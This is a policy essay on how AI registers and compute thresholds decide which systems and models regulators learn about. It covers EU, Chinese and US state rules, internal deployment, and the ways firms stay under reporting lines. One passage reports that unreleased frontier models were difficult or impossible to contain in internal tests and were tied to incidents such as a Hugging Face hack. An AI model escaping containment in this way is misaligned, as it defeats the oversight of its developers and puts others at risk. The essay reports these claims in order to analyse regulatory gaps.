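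Legislators had good reason to limit the high-risk category, because the Act attaches demanding duties to it, such as testing and documentation. Registering a system takes much less work. If a country relied on the EU database alone, it would make the mistake of letting the cut-off for the demanding duties also decide who has to register. The Dutch avoided this by putting categories A and B in the same register.

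China bases its cut-off on influence over the public, which its rules call "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities". A 2018 regulation on security assessments applies the phrase to forums, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and any other service through which people can express opinions or organise for some activity. Software that a bank uses internally to refuse loans would seem to fall outside this category, however many loans it refused. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also leave out organisations that develop or use it without offering it to the public.

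Companies file more systems than the rule's wording suggests, presumably because the test is vague and the regulator is powerful. For example, the registry includes Alibaba's customer-service bot for an online shop, which is unlikely to mobilise anyone. The exclusion suits the regulator, which mainly wants to know what can move public opinion, but it does not help a person with a grievance against a bank.

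### Too early or too old

Most rules leave out research, and few people would object, since a student's failed experiment, for example, affects nobody. It is harder to decide when research ends. The British duty begins once a tool reaches the pilot phase. The AI Act exempts testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, so it covers a trial on actual job applicants.

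The Act also exempts many systems already on the market. Its rules will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if the design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay out of the database permanently. Systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but those for private employers have none. The exemption reasonably spares firms from rebuilding products that were lawful when sold, but it is wider than that purpose requires, because registering a product doesn't involve rebuilding it. It also rewards firms that launch just before the December 2027 cutoff.

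### Models that never leave the laboratory

A duty that begins at release applies only if the developer eventually releases the system. Until recently, developers mostly did, so the duty was just delayed. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues).

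The delay may now become permanent. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and discussions about reserving future models for internal use. A register that waits for a public launch would never list a model reserved for internal use, even if the company used it every day.

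These sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't check how large the gap is. The models clearly exist, though, because the companies have shown off their work. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mills also reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

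Exempting unreleased models makes sense only if a model can't do much harm before release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives some of the reasons. Staff often use versions without the training that makes public models refuse harmful requests. Companies may also let internal models change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Internal models also don't produce the user complaints and researcher investigations that signal problems with public products.

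Some laws cover internal use, but none of them produces a list of internal models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available in that way. The law also requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't require them to list the models assessed. Legislators removed the assessments from the bill's public disclosure duties, according to a California Assembly analysis.

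New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its duties on internal use are nearly identical to California's. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew it every two years. This creates an actual register, but it lists companies rather than models, so the state will know which companies have frontier models but not how many each has or what the models can do.

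Both laws also require developers to explain how they review safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers a company's internal use of AI. The argument that it does is that the Act applies to systems a company puts into service, which it defines to include the company's own use. For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing them on the market. But under one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law), a model counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

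The same recital then exempts a model from these duties if a company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could say that its research assistant fits this description, but that would be hard to defend at Anthropic, where the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes roughly 90 per cent of internal code. A company might also claim the exemption for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that building the next commercial model should not qualify.

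Even if the EU's AI Act applies to internal models, regulators might not learn much about them. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers must submit a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For models used only internally, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. The database of high-risk systems wouldn't include these models either, because AI research is not one of the Act's high-risk uses.

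Older laws leave some room for a broader reading. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. But no one yet enforces a duty based on that reading, and California's definition rules it out for the public report.

There is a reasonable case for leaving internal models out. A public list would show rivals and spies what to steal. Internal models also change constantly. Kwon and Casper describe how staff may fine-tune a model daily, connect it to new tools and split it into variants, with no release to mark a finished version. Registering each variant separately would burden the company without helping anyone else.

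A confidential filing would meet the first objection, and a sensible trigger for filing would meet most of the second. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a risk report whenever a company begins internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model, with the report focused on the most capable or riskiest one. The company would still have to judge what counts as "substantially", and a regulator would need a way to check that judgment. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a more limited plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would require companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. The plan, which is still only a proposal, would reveal an important use of AI.

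## Reporting by computing power and the effects of size thresholds

A reporting duty that begins at release does not cover models that are never released. Some laws instead base the duty on the size of the training run. In the EU, a company may have to notify the European Commission of a very large general-purpose model during training, or even before training starts, which can be months before launch. A model intended only for the company's own staff could still fall outside this requirement.

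### Why regulators count operations

Officials mostly care about what a model can do, which nobody can measure before the model exists. The European Commission chose training compute as a substitute, though its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into one number, which a company can estimate fairly easily. Few companies can pay for the largest training runs, so a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that outsiders can check the number, at least roughly.

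For most language models the estimate takes one line of arithmetic:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. D is the number of training tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forwards takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

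A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. These figures are close to the ones Meta published for the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024.

A company can also estimate the computing power it uses from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. If it had 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second, and they averaged 40 per cent of that speed, the same training run would take about 66 days. Companies have to plan a run of this size in advance, so it is reasonable for the Commission to expect an estimate before the run starts.

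For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting 37 billion parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all 671 billion gives about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold, so an outsider who knew only the model's total parameter count would wrongly place it above the threshold.

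Compute also differs from model size. The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10²³, as a rough test of whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. In its worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below this threshold and one with 600 million exceeds it, because the smaller model trained on eleven times as much text. A first draft suggested 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smallest example models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were not typical of the models it wanted to cover.

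### The compute lines in law

Four legal texts have mattered most.

| Text | Line | Main duty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Issued 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce risks | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
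| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information; report serious incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The American order had a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also required companies that acquired or owned a very large cluster of AI chips to report its location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the size of training runs, estimates that the first publicly known models above 10²⁶ came out a few weeks later. Because the order also covered planned runs, officials may have heard about these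 models in advance, but the public never saw the reports.

The EU's short notification contains the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the company worked it out. A model that passes the compute threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A company can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to meet the full duties while the Commission considers the argument, and promising good safeguards doesn't help. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as presenting systemic risk. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

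California's governor signed the state's law on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law's compute threshold only determines which companies have duties, and no company has to report its compute. The heavier duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies.

New York's legislature first combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a test of whether the computing had cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Later amendments replaced the cost test with a revenue test like California's, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. This makes the law easier to apply, because companies already record revenue in their accounts. But a laboratory with billions from investors and no revenue now escapes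 the heavier duties, even if it trains the world's largest model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest a threshold based on a company's spending on AI research and development, which would cover that laboratory.

After the developer, the company renting out the chips often knows the most about a large training run. Attempts to make cloud firms report have mostly failed. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms report foreign customers who were training large models, but it hadn't finalised the rule when the executive order was revoked. California's SB 1047 would have made operators of large clusters identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains no such duty, and neither does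 the EU's AI Act.

The EU has a register of data centres under its energy efficiency rules. Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use every year. This could help a regulator find large sites, but it does little to distinguish sites that train models from sites that only store data.

As a result, the Commission has the developer's own estimate and no routine second source to compare it with. A threshold like this can fail if companies change what they do to stay on the convenient side of it, or change only what they report, and industrial regulators have seen many cases of both.

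### India's licences for factories nobody built

India's Industries (Development and Regulation) Act of 1951 required a licence to set up a large factory, expand one substantially or make a new product in one. The government wanted to steer investment into its five-year plans, prevent monopolies and protect small firms. Small new factories were exempt. The investment limit for this exemption was 500,000 rupees in the late 1950s, 1 million from 1960 and 2.5 million from 1964.

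The economist R. K. Hazari studied the licensing committee's papers for the government, and the figures in his interim report, *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy* (1966), support a size limit. From 1964 to mid-1966, projects above 10 million rupees made up only 13.5 per cent of applications but 69 per cent of proposed investment, so officials could have skipped most applications and still reviewed most of the investment.

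The trouble came from licensing above the limit. Officials could reject an application on the ground that the country had already licensed enough capacity for that product, whether or not anyone had built it. A licence was therefore useful even to a firm with no plans to build, because it reduced the capacity left for rivals to license.

Hazari looked most closely at the Birla group, one of India's largest family businesses. From 1957 to June 1966 it made 938 applications, counting some more than once, for almost every kind of industrial product. The committee approved 375. Of these, 209 needed imported machinery but did not seem to have got the further approval required to import it. Hazari wrote that "in a rash mood" one might say the group did not follow up about half its licences. One Birla company, Manjushree Industries, held licences or letters of intent for acrylic fibre, bamboo pulp,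 steel castings and cotton spinning. It had a share capital of 5,000 rupees and almost no assets.

Hazari concluded that the group tended "to pre-empt licensable capacity in many industries", but he called it an open question whether this kept rivals out. Another 119 of the group's import approvals matched nothing in the licensing papers he had seen, so his data were incomplete and half is probably too high. His final report, of September 1967, extended the suspicion to other groups that applied many times for the same product.

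Other inquiries found much the same. In 1964, a committee under T. Swaminathan reported that officials issued licences beyond their own targets and that many went unused for long periods, according to The 1991 Project's summary, *Final Report of the Industries Development Procedures Committee (1964)*. The Dutt committee found in 1969 that officials had granted several licences to the same business house within one industry, often with excessive capacity, according to The 1991 Project's *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee (1969)*.

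From 1967 India also reserved some products for small firms. The list started with 47 products and grew to more than 800. A firm that made a reserved product had to stop investing when it reached the ceiling, unless it gave up the product or agreed to export much of its output. The government dropped the reservations gradually, mostly after 1997. *In with the Big, Out with the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) found that employment and wages then grew faster in the districts more exposed to the change. Part of that growth came from existing firms that the ceiling had held back.

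Hoarding licences to shut out rivals, as Birla did, requires a quota, and none of the compute laws sets one. A company that notifies the Commission of ten enormous models doesn't prevent its rivals from training theirs. The gap between licences issued and factories built is more relevant, because an EU notification can also record an intention. A company can notify the Commission of a planned run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and then abandon it. Counting notifications without checking whether the runs took place would repeat the mistake India's planners made with licences.

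### French firms with 49 employees

In France, many duties start when a firm has 50 employees. In the years economists have studied most closely, these included setting up and funding a works council and a health and safety committee, sharing profits with staff, and drawing up a formal plan before larger layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally declines smoothly as size increases, but in these data it bulges just below 50 employees and then drops sharply, with more than twice as many firms reporting 49 employees as 50.

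They used the bulge to estimate what the rules cost. Their model assumes that the most able managers run the largest firms, and that some managers stay at 49 employees when growing past the threshold would cost more than it earned. The size of the bulge then indicates the cost of crossing the threshold, which they estimated as equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Their main estimate of the total loss was 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

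These numbers depend on firms that report 49 employees really having 49. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, compared firms' declared sizes with other administrative records and found that much of the bulge at 49 came from under-reporting. If so, the economic loss is smaller than the model implies, since many of the "missing" larger firms exist but report 49 employees. It also means that a register of firms by size is less reliable.

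A developer could respond to a compute threshold by training a smaller model than it wanted, or by training the model it wanted and choosing a low estimate of the compute used. The second is easier, because the Commission accepts any estimate that is accurate, in the company's best judgement, to within 30 per cent. A company could honestly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ operations when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, and a model over the 10²⁵ threshold would go unreported.

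### How a capable model can stay under the line

Nvidia is known to have designed around a numerical limit on AI computing, though the limit applied to chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within about a month Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that rate cut to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a reduced version of the H100, followed. This was legal, and Nvidia was open about it. The government tightened the rules a year later, but Chinese firms had already bought many of the chips, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

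There is no comparable public evidence of a developer shrinking a training run to stay under the EU's threshold or a state's. Researchers have mostly predicted how a threshold could fail. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines four techniques that could create a loophole: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, enlarging them, and using more computing power when the model runs. Developers already use these and similar techniques for ordinary commercial reasons, so a capable model can end up under the threshold without anyone trying to evade it.

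Distillation is probably the most important. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability using a fraction of the computing power. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier generates a trillion tokens of training data. Generating text requires only the forward step, so this takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 8 × 10²³ operations. A model with 30 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including that data, which takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. Under the Commission's guidelines, the small model's total is 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the threshold, because the company doesn't have to count the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the large model.

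The Commission counts the computing used to generate synthetic data, including samples the company discards. But this applies only to data that isn't publicly accessible, because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell from other public text. A company could therefore lower its total by posting the data online, although few companies would want to give their rivals that data. New York's first version of the RAISE Act addressed distillation directly by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. California's definition, which New York has since adopted, has no such rule.

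Fine-tuning someone else's model is even cheaper. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that many improvements made after the main training run helped as much as multiplying the training compute by five or more, and typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run. Under the Commission's one-third rule, which is a rough test, a firm that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the firm would have to use more than 1.2 × 10²⁵. The Commission expects few modifications to reach this level at present.

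The rule also has some odd results. If the firm can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission uses a third of the legal line instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A firm that spent 5 × 10²⁴ operations on the same model would then be a provider only if it didn't know the original figure. Or suppose one company releases a model and discloses that it took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line, and a second company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total passes 10²⁵, but the second company has added less than a quarter of the original amount, so on the rough test neither has to notify anyone.

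California counts the computing power used for a model's original training together with that used for any later modifications a developer makes to it. On one reading, a small firm that briefly fine-tunes an open model already above the threshold has itself trained a frontier model, though the revenue test would exempt it from the heavier duties. The European rule is probably too narrow, and California's is too broad if read this way.

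The Commission's rules deal better with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This has become a major part of building models that reason. The formula C = 6ND suits training on existing text and can badly underestimate the computing used in this stage, because the model may generate a great deal of text for each useful adjustment. But under the Commission's rules, computing that directly adjusts the model always counts, and the rule on discarded samples should mean that failed attempts count too. Training a separate model to score the attempts doesn't count. The Commission also treats everything the same company does with a model after the first large training run as part of that one model's life, so the company has to keep a running total of computing even after release.

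No compute threshold in force counts the computing used when people run a model. A model can often answer better if it works on a question for longer, or makes several attempts and picks the best. Two customers could run the same model, one for a second per question and the other for an hour, and the notified figure would be the same. Counting this computing would be difficult because the developer may not know how customers will use the model. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results, access to tools and number of users.

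Training methods also improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ two years later. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary law, without reopening the AI Act.

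A company can't lower its reported total by using less precise arithmetic, which chips do faster, because the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. A company that trained two models separately and merged them would have to add the two totals together. Failed experiments don't count, however, even when staff learnt from them how to do the final run with much less computation. A workable rule that included them would be hard to write, since a company would have to decide how much of several years' research belonged to each model.

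DeepSeek's V3 shows how far efficient training alone can go. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On many tests it scored close to o1, then OpenAI's leading public reasoning model. R1's extra training took little computing power compared with V3's original run, and by the published figures both models stayed well under 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek had good engineers and fewer chips than its American rivals, and there is no sign that it was thinking about European law.

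### Whether to keep the line, and where

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made one of the best-known cases against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that existing thresholds are likely to fail. Her evidence included small recent models that outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. She also doubted that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. If governments must use compute, she preferred a threshold that is adjusted as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

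Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones. He then signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10²⁶.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk, but claim it is the best available first filter. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer scrutiny, such as tests of what the model can do, and the results should inform which safeguards it needs. Capability tests are more informative than compute, but they can't be run until the model has been built, and a regulator can't test a model without knowing that it exists.

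Heim and Koessler's argument is stronger than Hooker's when applied to a register. An unnecessary notification takes a company perhaps a few days' work, while an unreported model may get no scrutiny. Hooker's criticism is much stronger against a law that attaches expensive duties to the threshold. The EU's law uses one threshold for both notification and the heavier duties, and leaves it to the company to contest the result. A lower threshold for notification and a separate test for the heavier duties would fit both arguments better.

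Governments are mostly discussing raising the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for this to ease the burden on their own firms. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. If the threshold instead covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, they expected it to capture about 15 new models a year.

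But more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, because models can reach dangerous abilities with less computing power. Whether to raise or lower it depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the leading models has to rise as they grow, while one meant to identify models that can do a particular kind of harm has to fall, since a model that could help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears. The AI Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, and the Commission does not read it as a fixed level of ability, so the law is closer to the first purpose.

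*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and pushed back work on the criteria for systemic risk. That order is unfortunate, because the Commission would use those criteria to catch a model like R1. Two months later, it still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass it within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

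### Estimates from outside

Outsiders can roughly estimate total computing power from chip sales, without anyone having to file a report. In January 2026, Epoch AI used the accounts of Nvidia and other chipmakers to estimate that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. Sales figures are a less reliable guide to who has the chips, particularly those smuggled into China.

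Satellite images can show where AI chips might be. Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers*, a public database started in November 2025, combines these images with building permits and company statements. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so Epoch counts the cooling units on and around the buildings to estimate how much power the site could use. Aerial photographs can also reveal equipment missing from a company's permit applications. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, although the company had applied for permits for only 15.

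Requests to connect to the electricity grid are a less reliable guide. American utilities complain that developers apply in several places for one planned data centre, so the requests overstate how much will be built, as the Birla group's licences did.

A site's power draw can be used to estimate how many operations its chips could perform. Suppose a site draws one gigawatt and each H100, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 1.4 kilowatts. The site then holds about 700,000 chips, which at 40 per cent of top speed could in principle perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in about ten hours. An inspector could conclude that the owner is able to exceed the threshold whenever it likes, but not that it has done so, because the chips might be used to answer customers' questions or run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024,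 and that the final training runs of released models accounted for only a minority of the amount spent on research.

Epoch uses the formula when the developer has published the model's parameter and token counts. Otherwise it works from reports about the hardware, or compares the model's test results with those of models whose compute it knows. It calls an estimate "confident" if the true value is probably within a factor of three. A confident estimate of 5 × 10²⁴ therefore means the true value is probably between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵. An estimate this uncertain would justify an inquiry to the company but not a fine.

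## How registrants choose their own category

Most registers let registrants decide for themselves whether a program that handles job applications only does "preparatory" work, or whether a government tool is a "principal basis" for a decision. The same registrants have to meet whatever duties follow from their answer. Outsiders can estimate the size of a training run, but they can't settle these questions with a similar calculation.

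### What the lighter category is worth

The heavier category usually requires testing, documentation and staff time. A firm that picks the lighter one saves that money, S. There is some chance, p, that an authority later overturns the choice. If so, the firm loses F, which includes any fine, the cost of doing the skipped work after all, and the sales it misses in the meantime. A firm that cares only about money gains from the lighter category when

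S > p × F

Suppose the heavier category would cost a firm €200,000, and a firm that wrongly chooses the lighter one has a 1 in 17 chance of being caught. To deter the firm, the fine would have to exceed 17 × €200,000, or €3.4 million. The example assumes a 1 in 17 chance because state auditors found at least 17 possible breaches of a New York City hiring law where the city's own check had found one.

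Few European firms would face a fine that large. For most breaches by providers, the AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two, and the European Union extended this rule to somewhat larger firms in July 2026. A provider with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €600,000. The authority would have to catch more than a third of misclassifications before the fine alone outweighed the saving.

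The Act is also lenient towards mistakes. Under Article 80, if an authority finds that a provider wrongly classed a system as not high-risk, it gives the provider a deadline to correct this. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to get round the rules. This is fair to honest firms, but a provider with a plausible excuse mostly risks paying its compliance costs late. F is then not much larger than S, and choosing the lighter category is profitable unless detection is close to certain.

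The formula leaves out reputation, which is hard to price. The law firm Gowling WLG lists reputational damage among the consequences of choosing too light a category, and a hospital might well drop a supplier that an authority had publicly corrected. The formula also leaves out the caution of some legal departments, which will choose the heavier category whenever they are unsure, even though this can mean needless cost and a late launch.

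Many firms are only trying to work out which category the law puts them in. Being unsure doesn't necessarily make them careful. A firm that thinks its system has an even chance of being high-risk would halve p, because an authority should overturn only a wrong choice. F would then have to exceed €6.8 million. The formula doesn't reliably predict what any one firm will do, but it gives a good reason to expect firms to err towards the lighter category more often than towards the heavier one.

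### How a European provider declares a system not high-risk

Under the AI Act, a provider first decides whether its product has one of the listed high-risk purposes, such as selecting job applicants. This depends on the purpose the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If none of the listed purposes applies, the provider has nothing to register.

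The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) try to limit how far providers can avoid the high-risk category through careful wording. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider promotes those uses in its marketing. If a provider presents a product as useful for almost anything, the product also counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

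If the product does have a listed purpose, the provider can still declare it not high-risk under Article 6(3). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), it needs to meet only one of four conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
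- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Act's examples of preparatory work include indexing and searching files and translating initial documents, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A system cannot qualify under any of the conditions if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, health or reliability.

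A program that copies each applicant's qualifications into a table could probably use the exemption, and a program that scores applicants could not. A program that highlights the "relevant" experience in each application is harder to classify. The recruiter still reads the applications and makes the decision, but with 400 applications, she may read only the highlighted parts. Two competent lawyers could easily disagree about whether the highlighting is preparatory.

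The European Commission's draft guidelines settle some of the easier cases. A provider can't escape the high-risk category just by requiring a human to review the output, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Splitting a product into harmless-looking modules doesn't work either. If the modules together materially influence decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as one system, and it applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

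### The dispute over the short entry

Under the original Act, a provider that used the exemption still had to register its system in the EU database, with a shorter entry than a high-risk system needs. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish that duty. In its explanatory memorandum, it said this would reduce the burden on providers whose systems "are only used for narrow or procedural tasks". But this assumes that providers have classified their systems correctly, which the entries would help outsiders check. The Commission provided no impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical. In January 2026 the EU's two data protection bodies advised against the change, warning that it would tempt providers to claim the exemption without good reason.

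The final law of July 2026 keeps the duty to register these systems, and its recitals call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But the law no longer requires the entry to include a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk (point 7) or a list of the member states where it was available (point 9). Statewatch's *Annex II* preserves the earlier wording of both points.

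Under the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Annex VIII* (2026), the provider still gives its contact details, the product's trade name and intended purpose, the condition it relies on, and whether the product is still on the market. An entry might read "reads job applications and extracts work history; preparatory task; on the market". Under the old rule, the provider might also have stated that the product never scores or ranks applicants, and a recruiter who had seen it do so could have reported the statement as false. The remaining entry is so general that it would be hard to contradict.

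Entries for exempted products also omit the countries where they are sold, though entries for high-risk systems still name them. A rejected applicant in Portugal can't tell from the entry whether anyone sells the product there, and the Portuguese authority can't use the database to list the exempted products on its market.

National authorities can get the missing reasons by asking for the provider's full assessment, which the provider must document before the product goes on sale. Under the amended Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority, the national office that polices products. Journalists, competitors and applicants have no such right.

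Deleting the summary saves very little work for a provider that has already written a full assessment, and it leaves an authority that has a thousand exempted products to choose from with less to help it decide which assessments to request. The case for the deletion is that many summaries would have been boilerplate, written by lawyers to reveal as little as possible, and that is probably true. Keeping the entry was the more important half of the compromise, because a provider still has to make its claim in public, under its own name, before anyone asks.

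### New York's missing audits

The EU's classification rules don't apply yet, so there are no European data on how providers choose. New York City has some experience with a similar choice. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers screen applicants or decide on promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year, and must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

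The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software with only one required to publish an audit, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

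In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what an applicant could find out. They drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly firms that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job adverts, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

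A search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit. This low number may not mean that lawbreaking was widespread, because only employers using a tool that met the definition had to publish. The compliance rate could be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if all of the other 253 employers used such a tool, to 100 per cent, if none did.

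Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has no audit on its website and the public cannot tell why. The employer may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may be waiting for an auditor. It may also have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition, or it may have an audit but prefer not to publish it.

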